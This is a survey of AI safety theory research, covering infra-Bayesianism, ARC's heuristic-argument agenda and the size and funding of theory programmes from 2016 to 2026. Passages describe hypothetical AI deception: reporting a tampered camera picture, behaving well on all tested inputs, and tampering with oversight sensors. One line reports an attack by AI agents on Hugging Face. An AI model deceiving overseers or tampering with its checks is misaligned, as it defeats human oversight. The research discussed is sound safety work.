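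An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the world and leaves the rest open. For each possible action *x*, hypothesis *h* gives a set of distributions $h(x)$ over the outcomes *y*. The value of the hypothesis is the best reward that the agent can guarantee under it:

$$V_h = \max_x \; \min_{P \in h(x)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

For example, suppose a courier chooses between a bridge and a tunnel each morning and earns one point for arriving on time. The courier has two hypotheses about the chance of arriving on time:

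| | Bridge | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 60–70% | 40–100% |
| Hypothesis B | 20–100% | 50–60% |

Neither hypothesis specifies where in its range the chance of arriving on time will fall on a given day, and that chance may change with the weather or the courier's habits. Under A, the courier should take the bridge, because it guarantees at least a 60% chance and the tunnel only 40%. Under B, the tunnel is better because it guarantees 50%. A courier who replaced each range under A with its midpoint would compare 65% with 70%, choose the tunnel and perhaps arrive late on 60% of days.

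The courier doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but can do well by taking the bridge until its record falls clearly below 60%, which rules out A, and then switching to the tunnel. The measure of success is regret, the gap between the guaranteed reward under the true hypothesis and the reward the courier actually gets. Over 1,000 days the guaranteed reward is 600 points if A is true and 500 if B is. If B is true but the bridge happens to be on time 90% of the time, the courier never switches to the tunnel and earns 900 points instead of the guaranteed 500, so an agent that plans for the worst can still benefit from good luck.

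Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, gave a general theory of how fast such regret must grow. Part of their method imitates a prediction market, a device that logical induction had also used. One of their results concerns an agent that repeats a task in a world with *S* states and *A* actions, where each attempt lasts *H* steps. After *T* attempts, its regret is at most about

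$$H\sqrt{S^3 A T},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was about $H^2 (S A T^2)^{1/3}$, which grows faster with *T*. If we ignore constants, the new bound is smaller once *T* exceeds $S^7 A / H^6$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps this takes 40 attempts, but with 100 states it takes 400 million.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm also needs too much computation to be practical. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, October 2026) gave the first efficient algorithm for a special case, in which the agent has no states to keep track of and each hypothesis sets linear limits on the average outcome of each action. A simple version repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the results to reduce noise. It keeps a set of outcomes that it treats as possible, enlarges the set whenever an average falls outside it, and then chooses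 the action with the best worst case. Its regret over $T$ rounds grows as $T^{2/3}$, while that of a refined version grows as $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, these rates give about 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless P = NP. This is an obstacle to those extensions, but others remain open. They see AI alignment as a problem of several agents learning about one another with incomplete knowledge, and they called their result a small step towards solving it. No one has yet turned the theory into a method for training a system that people use.

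Infra-Bayesianism is the clearest example of a slow field in agent foundations since logical induction. Kosoy's earlier work introduced the problem, Appel and Kosoy improved its bounds in 2025, and Kosoy and Pathak made a special case efficient in 2026. Kosoy now works at the Technion in Israel and at the small Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, where Pathak also works and Appel was affiliated in 2025. The programme has stalled in headcount, staying tiny while the wider field grew, but it continues to produce results.

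### Heuristic arguments

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, says ARC is known for being unusually theoretical and abstract. ARC studies how to predict what a trained network will do in untested situations.

In its first technical report, in December 2021, ARC looked for a way to make an AI report what it knows, a problem it called "eliciting latent knowledge". In the main example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could tamper with the camera so that the picture looks normal after the diamond has gone. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is missing, but training it to give answers that people approve of could teach it to describe the picture instead.

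One possible solution, called mechanistic anomaly detection, was to understand why the network makes its usual predictions. If the picture normally looks right because the diamond is there, an alarm should sound when it looks right for some other reason. This required a theory of what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour. Formal proof would be too demanding a standard, because nobody can prove much about a large network.

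In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu therefore looked for a formal version of the rough arguments that mathematicians already use. In these arguments, two quantities count as independent until somebody gives a reason why they are not. A classic example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about 7.2% of numbers are prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 0.52% of the time. But if *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2, which doubles the estimate to 1.05%. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 0.79%, and the larger primes lower it to about 0.69%, which closely matches the counts.

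Each new argument revises the estimate without proving anything. The main open problem Christiano and colleagues left was whether an algorithm could take any collection of such arguments and return a sensible estimate, accepting the valid ones without letting spurious ones distort the result. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a doctoral thesis on related questions, found that heuristic arguments are common in number theory and theoretical computer science but that little earlier work gave formal rules for them.

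### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC's hopes depend on the assumption that surprising behaviour always has an explanation, an idea that its *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it because a deviation with no reason behind it would be an outrageous coincidence.

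ARC turned the principle into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits so that no two inputs give the same output. A circuit on 30 bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves randomly, about one in 1,024 of their outputs, or about 1,000 in total, should also end in ten zeros. The chance that none do is less than one in $10^{400}$, so if none do, there should be a reason.

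According to the conjecture, a fast checking program can recognise such reasons. For every circuit with no such case, the program would accept some reasonably short explanation, which could be much weaker than a proof, but for at least 99% of random circuits it would accept none. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

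Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, clarified that the conjecture does not assume a reason for patterns that occur by luck. Ten bits are enough to single out one of about 1,000 patterns, and if each has a 1% chance of occurring, about ten will occur by luck. He added that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if random circuits turned out to have the unusual property more often than expected, though he thought this very unlikely. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

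### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's change of course

In 2025 David Matolcsi, who had worked at ARC for a little over a year, explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he had become sceptical. His three posts covered finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating very small probabilities. ARC recommended them in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

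One difficulty in finding explanations is deciding how much to explain. A language model predicts text well partly because of what it has learned about the world, so an explanation has to take some facts as given and derive others. A commenter defended ARC by comparing this problem with ordinary training. A network doesn't have room to memorise separately that apples fall and that pears fall, yet training finds the general rule without anyone specifying when to generalise. The comparison makes a good search for explanations seem possible but does not show how to build one. An ARC researcher instead thought the best case for the work rested on an intermediate goal, a well-developed theory of heuristic arguments, and not on the complete plan that Matolcsi had criticised.

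Other people moved towards ARC's view. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, by a former critic who had spent about three months at ARC, calls itself a nuanced "I was wrong" post.

Later that year ARC adopted a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. The simplest way to estimate how often a network misbehaves is to run it on random inputs and count the failures, but this doesn't work for rare disasters. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Its probability is $10^{-18}$, so finding it by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew this structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

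ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for every kind of network, an estimator that works from the network's structure can do at least as well as random sampling in the same time, given a suitable explanation of the network. With time for $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, its average squared error should be at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case to do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure.

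The estimator can run the network on some inputs, but it must not assume that the others behave the same way. Suppose it tries 100 of a million inputs, the network outputs 1 each time, and its only explanation suggests an average of zero. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. ARC's estimator would return 100 in a million, or 0.0001, until somebody gave it a reason to think the remaining inputs were similar. This caution matters for safety because a deceptive system might behave well on every input tested.

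By late 2025 ARC had a method that matched sampling for estimating the share of directions that lie on the positive side of several random planes. It also had a second such method for networks with random weights, though its researchers were still checking the proof. The second method starts with simple statistics of the inputs, such as averages and correlations, and works out how they change layer by layer. For trained networks, ARC had partial progress on one narrow case, in which training adjusts only the last of two layers. The limited progress on trained networks is the main gap in the evidence, because a random network has no learned behaviour to explain.

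*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by one of the centre's researchers, describes problems with the rest of the plan. Nobody had turned anomaly detection into a precise conjecture, and it was "mostly on the back burner". ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe a network's structure and use the description, and the post says continued failure would be a "huge red flag". It also calls the question of what to align the system to the most neglected part of the agenda. Matolcsi's doubts about anomaly detection therefore mostly still stand, but the work on estimation has advanced since he wrote.

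ARC has not stalled or shrunk. Two of its recent posts credit a total of ten researchers, visitors and collaborators, and it has launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve ARC's estimates for random networks. After OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* that he was back as executive director and expected the centre to grow rapidly.

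He described the research as a bet that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thought very likely, and a second bet that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network, which he thought less than 50% likely. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He still preferred the work to his other options, because he saw a 20–30% chance that existing safety methods would fail before AI became broadly superhuman and thought ARC's approach was the most promising alternative. If the approach is wrong, he thought ARC had a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

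## Researchers and papers by subfield, 2016 to 2026

Most theory programmes in AI safety have never had more than a handful of people, so two or three departures can turn a stalled programme into a shrinking one. The best evidence on their size is a list of safety organisations from September 2025, a series of annual reviews that began in 2023, and a few counts of papers and forum posts. No source gives yearly headcounts by topic for the whole decade. Headcounts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full working time.

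### Counting by organisation

The September 2025 list covers 70 organisations that do technical AI safety research, with a founding year, a single topic and a number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for each. Those still active total 620 FTEs. The same compiler had estimated about 300 for 2022.

The compiler found the organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profile and publications and guessed its size intuitively. A second version of the list gives a total of 604, and one organisation appears twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other.

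Three active groups come under agent foundations. Alex Altair's Dovetail has 5 FTEs and Orthogonal has 1. The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), where Kosoy works on infra-Bayesianism, has 2. Together they have 8 FTEs, or 1.3% of the field. ARC has 4 under a separate heading for theoretical research. By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research have 100 between them. All three specialise in evaluations, which are tests of what trained AI models can do and how they behave.

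These topic totals are most accurate for small groups that work on one topic. The list counts all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs under interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, although Arb Research names more than ten safety teams at the company, including teams for control and model welfare. The list also has no heading for corrigibility or impact measures, so researchers who work on them are counted under another topic or left out. Max Harms, for example, works on corrigibility at MIRI, which since 2024 has appeared only in a separate list of policy and advocacy organisations.

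### Why the list hides shrinking programmes

The compiler assumed that each organisation had its present number of staff in every year since its founding, so one that opened in 2015 and has 10 FTEs today counts as 10 in 2015. The 2022 version assumed steady growth from a small start to the current size. Under both methods, an organisation's staff count can fall only if it closes.

By this method, agent foundations had 10 FTEs in 2016, all at MIRI. The total rose to 12 in 2017 with CORAL, 17 in 2022 with Dovetail and 18 in 2023 with Orthogonal. It fell to 8 in 2024, when MIRI closed its theory team and its 10 FTEs were no longer counted.

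Few of these figures match what is known about the groups. MIRI had seven research fellows in 2016, then expanded and later lost staff, but the list has 10 throughout. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), Altair said Dovetail averaged two people in 2024, but the list has 5 for every year from 2022. The peak of 18 is therefore probably too high.

The drop to 8 is also misleading because Demski, Garrabrant and others from MIRI carried on as independent researchers, and the list has no general row for independents. The 2022 version had such a row, with about 80 people, including some academics and trainees. If Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat each count as one FTE, agent foundations has 11 and its share rises to about 1.8%.

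Other kinds of research have the same problem. The September 2025 list shows no change in David Krueger's group at Cambridge, giving it 15 FTEs in every year since 2016. But the 2023 annual review put his lab at 12, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* recorded the Cambridge group as inactive and put his lab in Montreal at between 1 and 10.

Projecting today's sizes into the past also inflates the early field. Google DeepMind is listed with 30 FTEs in every year since 2010, and OpenAI with 15 in every year since 2016. AI Impacts, which counted at the time, put DeepMind at three to four and OpenAI at no more than 1.5 in 2016. The rows for organisations founded by 2016 add up to 108 FTEs for that year, while Benjamin Todd estimated that the field had about 30 researchers in 2017. The compiler agreed with a reader that the figure for 2015, about 50, was too high.

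Theory's share of the field probably fell much more steeply than the list suggests. The list shows agent foundations falling from 9% of the field in 2016 to 1.3% in 2025. In the figures AI Impacts collected, however, MIRI's seven fellows made up more than half of the dozen or so people in the main technical teams. They had just decided to spend half their time on problems closer to machine learning.

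The same assumption makes the whole field's growth look slower. The compiler's fitted curve rises 21% a year, while growth from Todd's 30 researchers in 2017 to 620 in 2025 would be about 46% a year. The two counts define the field differently, so the true rate could lie between 21% and 46%.

### Who is missing

A researcher at CHAI objected that the list counts only people at organisations that say they work on AI safety, which leaves out many academics who do the same work under other names. The list had CHAI at 10 FTEs, but the researcher estimated about 18. The researcher added that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that describe their work as AI safety. The compiler accepted the main point. Another reader thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 listed.

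Another critic noticed that the compiler's figures for past years kept going up. The 2022 version gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, and the 2025 version gave more than 100. The critic argued that if today's figure is as incomplete as the earlier ones were, the true number might be 50 to 100% higher. Part of the increase came from the new assumption about constant size, which weakens the argument. If the critic is right, the field has 930 to 1,240 FTEs, and the 8 in agent foundations are 0.6% to 0.9% of it.

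The missing academics and company staff probably do mostly experimental work, so counting them would lower theory's share. Counting independent researchers would raise it, since independent theorists make up a larger part of a small programme. Neither correction would bring agent foundations close to its 2016 share.

### Three annual reviews

Arb Research's annual reviews sort the field by research agenda, which suits this question better than sorting by organisation. The first covered 2023, and each estimates full-time equivalents (FTEs) for many agendas. The table shows the main theory programmes, followed by three kinds of language-model work. Post-training means adjusting a language model after its initial training, largely with human feedback. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its faults.

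| Programme | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | no entry | 2 (Dovetail only) | no estimate; tiling agents 1–10 |
| Corrigibility | 3 | 1–10 | two entries, 1–10 each |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Heuristic arguments | no estimate | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | about 2 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Evaluations | about 63 | 100+ | 100+ for capability tests alone |
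| Red-teaming | no estimate | 10–50 | 100+ |
| Post-training | about 1,000 | 1,000+ | over 500 |

The estimates are rough because the reviewers relied on public information and spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. A range of 1–10 is almost useless for tracking the size of a small programme, because the programme could lose nine of its ten people and stay in that range.

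The apparent halving of post-training is not evidence of a decline, because "over 500" and "1,000+" are lower limits. Both would be correct if 1,200 people did this work. Arb Research also qualifies the 2025 figure with the words "in some sense". It can be hard to decide whom to count. In 2024 OpenAI's safety systems group had 80 FTEs, but many of them worked on blocking offensive language and copyright violations. The September 2025 list, which gives OpenAI 15, clearly uses a narrower definition.

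The categories also changed from year to year. Agent foundations had no entry of its own in the main list for 2023. In 2024 the reviewers listed MIRI's agent foundations work among inactive programmes, noting that some of the team were continuing elsewhere, and gave Dovetail a separate entry. The 2025 edition had an agent foundations entry with eight names, but this was not a revival, because it gathered people who were already there. Five of the eight had appeared under Dovetail in 2024, and two of the others, Demski and Eisenstat, had come from MIRI. According to *Methodology*, which describes how Arb Research made the 2025 edition, the agendas had become less "charisma-based" and more about types of solution. The number of names is also a poor guide to FTEs, since the five names under Dovetail in 2024 amounted to only two FTEs.

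Corrigibility is harder to follow. The 2023 entry listed Marcus Hutter, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, with three FTEs. It mentioned Thornley only as further reading, and the reviewer complained that the people in one excellent online discussion of corrigibility were not working on the subject. The 2024 entry listed Cohen, Harms, Thornley, Wentworth and Lorell. Only Cohen appears in all three editions. The programme may have grown, or the reviewers may have found more of the people already in it.

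The learning-theoretic agenda has the clearest figures, with two FTEs in 2023 and three in both 2024 and 2025. According to a 2024 footnote, the British agency ARIA was paying Kosoy for related work on AI with formal safety guarantees, so three may slightly overstate the time spent on the agenda itself.

Evaluations grew quickly. The 2023 estimate was 13 FTEs on ARC's evaluation team and about 50 elsewhere. That team later split off as METR, which has 31 FTEs in the September 2025 list, while ARC, where the theorists stayed, has 4. By 2025 evaluations were so large that the reviewers split them into twelve entries. The lowest estimates for these entries add up to 361 FTEs, but this total counts some people more than once because the reviewers allowed people to appear in several entries.

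### Counting papers and posts

Publication counts avoid some of these problems, since a paper has a date and a subject. According to a 2022 analysis, new preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers, rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, and forum posts grew faster than preprints.

The annual reviews link to about 200 works for 2023, 300 for 2024 and 800 for 2025. *Methodology* attributes the last jump to growth in the field and a more thorough search by the reviewers. They collected preprints whose title or summary mentioned "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability", everything by about 120 known safety researchers, and every post on the Alignment Forum. They selected about 700 from more than 2,000 candidates. The reviewers acknowledge that they mostly captured work on problems that people can already write papers about, which puts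 early-stage theory at a disadvantage.

In these lists, heuristic arguments had five entries in both 2024 and 2025. The learning-theoretic agenda had four entries plus a set of introductory lectures in 2024, and six entries in 2025. Both programmes kept up their output, but each would have had about 13 entries in 2025 if it had grown as fast as the whole list. Natural abstractions grew faster than the whole list, from three entries to ten.

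Corrigibility went from three entries to 19, but much of the increase comes from a wider category. The 2025 edition divides the subject in two, and the second part includes three papers by cryptographers on hidden backdoors in neural networks, a subject far from the shutdown problem. Neth's paper on the off-switch game belongs to corrigibility but appears under agent foundations.

| Topic in the 2025 review | Works listed |
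|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 |
| Tiling agents | 4 |
| Corrigibility | 19 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 6 |
| Heuristic arguments | 5 |
| Natural abstractions | 10 |
| Evaluations and red-teaming, twelve entries | 183 |

The six theory topics together have 54 works, about 7% of the list. That is much larger than their share of the headcount, probably because a forum post counts the same as a long paper and theorists publish many posts. The numbers for evaluations are slightly too high because several works appear twice, some within a single entry.

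The 2025 review also contains errors in its titles. A member of one group it covers reported that three of the group's listed works had invented titles, although the links led to real papers, and that a listed criticism of the group's work did not exist. The reviewers had used language models to sort and filter the links before checking them by hand. Such mistakes matter little for large topics, but for a programme with five works, one or two false entries would distort the count.

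Agent foundations' share of papers in *Whose Safety?* collapsed, but the number of agent foundations papers could have stayed level if the field published about 1,000 papers in 2025. Arb Research's 2,000 candidate links make that total plausible, though they include posts and organisations as well as papers.

A small programme's output also depends on a few people. The compiler of the organisation list fitted a curve to six months of Alignment Forum posts in 2022. The curve implies that for every 80 people who wrote one post, about 16 wrote two and 6 wrote three. If the most productive member of an eight-person programme leaves, its output can therefore fall by a much larger share than its headcount.

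### What the reviews list as inactive

The 2024 review lists five items as inactive: MIRI's agent foundations work, the Future of Humanity Institute (which closed that year), Krueger's Cambridge lab, one group's experiments on interactions between language models, and what the reviewers call "old-school OpenAI". The last item covers the company's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams and many staff who had left. The 2025 review adds half of FAIR (Meta's long-running AI research laboratory) and a line of work on the science of evaluations.

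Language-model teams therefore close too, and more of the items on these lists are experimental than theoretical. After the Superalignment team closed, researchers at OpenAI and other companies continued the same kind of work in larger numbers, whereas the members of MIRI's team had to find their own funding when it closed, and no organisation of similar size replaced it.

These lists can miss a programme whose researchers take up other subjects, as with impact measures. No edition so far has listed impact measures as inactive, but the main lists for 2023 and 2024 have no entry for them either, although the 2023 reviewer would include an agenda if even one person had recently worked on it. That reviewer had entered the field about five years earlier and remarked that the active agendas had changed completely since then.

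### Which programmes lost people

Agent foundations is the only programme with a documented loss of staff, at MIRI in 2024. It is now about the same size as it was in 2016. By the end of 2016, MIRI's seven fellows were spending about half their time on the older agenda, or 3.5 to 7 FTEs depending on how far the split had taken effect. In 2025, Dovetail, CORAL and Orthogonal together had 5 to 8 FTEs, plus a few independent researchers. The programme shrank after its peak but looks stalled over the whole decade, while the field around it grew many times over.

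Research on impact measures also shrank, judging by output. Papers appeared steadily between 2018 and 2020, but the reviews three years later had no entry for the subject. Nobody counted the researchers at the peak, so the loss can only be gauged from the few names on those papers.

The learning-theoretic agenda stayed at two or three people. ARC's work on heuristic arguments began after 2021, and the estimates since 2024 show no clear change.

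The reviews list more corrigibility researchers than in 2023, and those researchers publish more, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the field grew or the searches just got better. There is no headcount for the quiet years from 2018 to 2022.

The headcount for assistance games is just as unclear, because the 2024 review combines them with other research on learning rewards, for a total of 10 or more FTEs. CHAI's 10 or 18 people also work on many other subjects. Quantilizers come under "mild optimisation", which has about two FTEs listed for 2023 and a question mark for 2024.

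The latest of these figures are from November 2025, eight months before the attack on Hugging Face that preceded Christiano's return to ARC, so they do not include the growth he expected there.

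## Whether money and jobs in language-model research caused the decline

People who blame language-model research for the decline of the theory programmes claim that money and jobs in that research grew steeply after about 2020, that theorists and newcomers followed them, and that theory would otherwise have grown. Each claim needs its own evidence. Even if language-model work attracted every newcomer, for example, the theory programmes might have stayed small without it.

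### How much the money grew

Spending on AI safety was rising fast before language models dominated the field, from about $6.6 million in 2016 to $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in effective altruism, the movement that supplied most of the field's money, spent about $40 million on it in 2019. In 2022 Open Philanthropy alone gave about $73 million, and three smaller funds brought the total close to $120 million. That total includes about $32 million promised by the FTX Future Fund, which collapsed that November and may not have paid all of it. Spending grew about sixfold from 2016 to 2019 and threefold from 2019 to 2022, though these figures do not all count the same things.

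The number of safety jobs at AI companies grew later. DeepMind and OpenAI had about five safety researchers between them in 2016. A rough estimate from 2023 is that the two companies and Anthropic, founded in 2021, had between 20 and 80. In the same estimate, the median salary was about $290,000 at OpenAI and $360,000 at Anthropic, and the assumed cost of each researcher, including overheads, was about $600,000 a year. An independent theorist could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, whose median grant was $23,000.

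The grants to particular groups listed below show what kinds of work donors supported. The list omits many other grants, so it cannot show theory's share of total funding.

| Year | Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | CHAI | $5.6 million over five years | assistance games and related subjects |
| 2021 | CHAI | $11 million over five years | assistance games and related subjects |
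| 2022 | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | machine-learning safety and training |
| 2022 | ARC | $3.4 million from two funders | theory and evaluations |
| 2022 | Lionel Levine, Cornell | $1.5 million promised by FTX | alignment theory |
| 2025 | Timaeus | $1.6 million | mathematics of how networks learn |
| 2025 | FAR.AI | over $30 million from several funders | mostly experiments, plus events |

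Until 2022, theorists could win grants about as large as those for experimental groups, and CHAI's yearly income from Open Philanthropy doubled. The two grants from 2025 differ much more in size. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus* gives the smaller figure, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) gives the larger and lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the donors.

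Public calls for proposals also favoured experiments. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered $20 million over two years for safety research, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy, and sought better ways to monitor trained systems and work out their internal logic. Open Philanthropy's own call in 2025 set aside about $40 million for 21 research areas. Seventeen dealt mainly with experiments on trained models, such as trying to provoke misbehaviour or reading a network's internal states. Two were theoretical. One was estimating the probability of rare failures from a network's structure, which is ARC's subject, and the other was studying which solutions training tends to favour. Two more, on clearer concepts of risk and on ambitious new ideas for aligning superintelligence, were open to theorists. None was about decision theory, corrigibility or impact measures.

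Funding for language-model work rose steeply, and by 2025 the largest funder's main open call had little room for the older theory programmes.

### Who followed the money

It takes a lot of money to get established scientists to change subjects. The economist Kyle Myers studied targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health and estimated in 2020 that it takes about $1 million to get a scientist to change direction by a small amount, one standard deviation on his measure of how similar two subjects are. Ryan Hill and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and reported in 2025 that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has. They found that this "pivot penalty" has grown over five decades.

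These results come from much larger and older fields, but they suggest where to look for researchers diverted by money or jobs. Two years of an industry job would cost more than Myers's $1 million, so companies could afford to move a theorist who was willing to go. Newcomers have no earlier work to leave behind and face no penalty for moving, so better-paid work should affect their choices most. Agent foundations fits this pattern. Most of MIRI's former theorists whose later work is public kept to their old questions, while the field grew by adding people who had never worked on those questions.

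Research on impact measures offers the best example of established researchers changing fields. Turner and Krakovna, the leading authors on impact measures, both went on to run experiments on language models. Their move doesn't show whether they went for the jobs, out of interest in the subject, or because they thought powerful AI would be built from such models.

Stuart Armstrong, who proposed utility indifference, did give a reason for leaving theory. By 2022 he was running a company that worked on how an AI should extend its goals to new situations. In an exchange Soares published that year, Armstrong wrote that after many years he and his colleagues had concluded that the key insights would not come from philosophy, mathematics or modelling. He wrote that these methods had been useful but had run their course, perhaps temporarily, and that practical experiments were now needed.

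His company's first experiment used image classifiers, programs that sort pictures. In the training pictures, smiling faces always came with the same written word, so the training data did not show whether the label referred to the face or the text. The program then received unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word conflicted, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. It had to detect that the label had two possible meanings and have a person choose the right one. Soares thought this was a useful tool but could not see how it would help give a very capable AI a chosen goal.

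Armstrong's account fits a dead end in the research better than it fits researchers being drawn away by money and jobs, because his reason concerned how much theory could still achieve. It is weaker evidence than a published obstacle, since he named no theorem or counterexample. He also had a commercial reason to prefer experiments, as he planned to sell the method to companies that wanted their algorithms to behave well in new situations.

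### Programmes that slowed before the boom

Work on quantilizers stalled soon after Taylor's 2015 proposal, MIRI turned to its private engineering projects in 2017, and corrigibility theory had gone quiet by about 2018. Money for language-model research cannot have caused any of these changes, because OpenAI did not release GPT-2 until 2019, GPT-3 until 2020 and ChatGPT until November 2022. Impact measures are the only programme whose slowdown fits the timing of the diversion argument, since the main run of papers ended in October 2020.

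Machine learning in general might have attracted people before language-model research did, because DeepMind and OpenAI were already hiring safety researchers in 2016. But this does not explain MIRI's change of course, because the institute looked for an alternative to gradient descent and funded that search with its own money.

It is more plausible that the boom stopped the programmes from recovering after 2020, but the evidence is mixed. Corrigibility theory revived during the boom, ARC began its theoretical work in 2021, and more researchers published on natural latents and related ideas. MIRI also had enough money to keep its theorists when it let them go in 2024. But AFFINE raised relatively little for MIRI's former theorists, and the 2025 call for proposals had no area for their work.

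### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute, one of the two organisations that did almost all AI safety work in 2014, closed for a reason unrelated to language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded it in 2005, and it belonged to Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy. Armstrong proposed utility indifference there, and he and Benjamin Levinstein worked there on an early impact measure.

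According to the institute's account, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The freeze began just as donors were spending more on AI safety than ever, so the institute could not use that money to replace people who left.

The institute's closure is therefore one of the losses that neither diversion to language-model research nor a mathematical obstacle explains. It probably did less direct damage to the theory programmes than the closure of MIRI's team, because the institute worked on many subjects, including pandemics and AI governance, and Armstrong had already started his company. But the institute was one of very few places where researchers could study such questions for years on a university salary, and nothing comparable replaced it in Oxford.

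### Searching under the streetlight

Some theorists blame the decline on how the field selects its researchers. John Wentworth, co-author of the theory of natural latents, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most safety researchers work on easy problems rather than the ones that matter most for human survival. He compared them to the drunk man in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

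His main explanation is selection. He imagines two graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of support from a training programme or a small grant. Alice studies ARC's problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. She comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into AI governance. Bob works on training AIs through debate, produces some small results and feels he is making progress. His funders can see the results but can't easily tell whether they will ever matter, so they renew his grant. After several rounds of this, most of the field consists of people like Bob, even if nobody is greedy or dishonest.

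Wentworth added that companies choose among theories of safety in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly will adopt the ideas of the expert whose views best fit that plan. He also described researchers flinching from hard problems. A researcher notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier. Later she justifies the switch, for example by saying that future AIs will solve the hard part.

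His remedy was better recruitment. Most recent newcomers had come through university effective altruism clubs, and he thought an ordinary science graduate lacked the technical background to start work on the hard problems. He wanted people at about the level of a postdoctoral physicist, working in a community of their own, and mentioned the theory conference ILIAD as an example.

Alice's case differs from diversion because she leaves when she is stuck, and would leave even if no better job existed. She also does not join a language-model team. MIRI similarly turned to policy when it lost hope in its research. If Wentworth is right, extra money for theory would do little unless funders were prepared to support people through years without visible results.

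Soares had made a similar complaint in 2022. He expected an AI's abilities to extend suddenly to new kinds of task without its good behaviour doing the same, and thought almost nobody was working on this problem. He thought most newcomers chose plans that missed it or studied local features of current systems that had little to do with it. He made an exception for research on the inner workings of networks, which he wanted more of, though he doubted it would go deep enough.

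Soares credited a few theorists, including Garrabrant and Kosoy, with trying to tackle the hard part. At the pace of the previous decade, he expected such work to take a century to produce an adequate understanding of minds. He thought having fifty people try instead of three to six might help, because one of them might find an idea that made the rest easier. If progress rose in proportion to the number of people, fifty would need 6 to 12 years instead of 100. Research seldom scales like that, but the calculation shows why Soares, who summed up his forecast as "death by problem not assailed", thought neglect mattered more than difficulty.

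Neither writer tried to prove that the field was on the wrong track. Wentworth assumed it was and linked to earlier arguments, and his Alice, Bob and Carol are fictional. Commenters offered some informal evidence. One had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority chose comfortable, tractable problems. Another recalled people saying openly, about five years earlier, that the real problems were too hard, that they needed to eat, and that they would seek funding for something vaguely related. The second comment is the most direct testimony for diversion in the discussion, but it describes about 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

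Other commenters rejected the premise. One thought that about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were helping with the main problem, and doubted that Wentworth could persuade them otherwise. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that most work in any field is poor and that good work gets done anyway. He argued that progress on a hard problem often does not look like work on its central difficulty, and compared Wentworth with the linguists who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching and kept waiting for an approach that tackled meaning directly.

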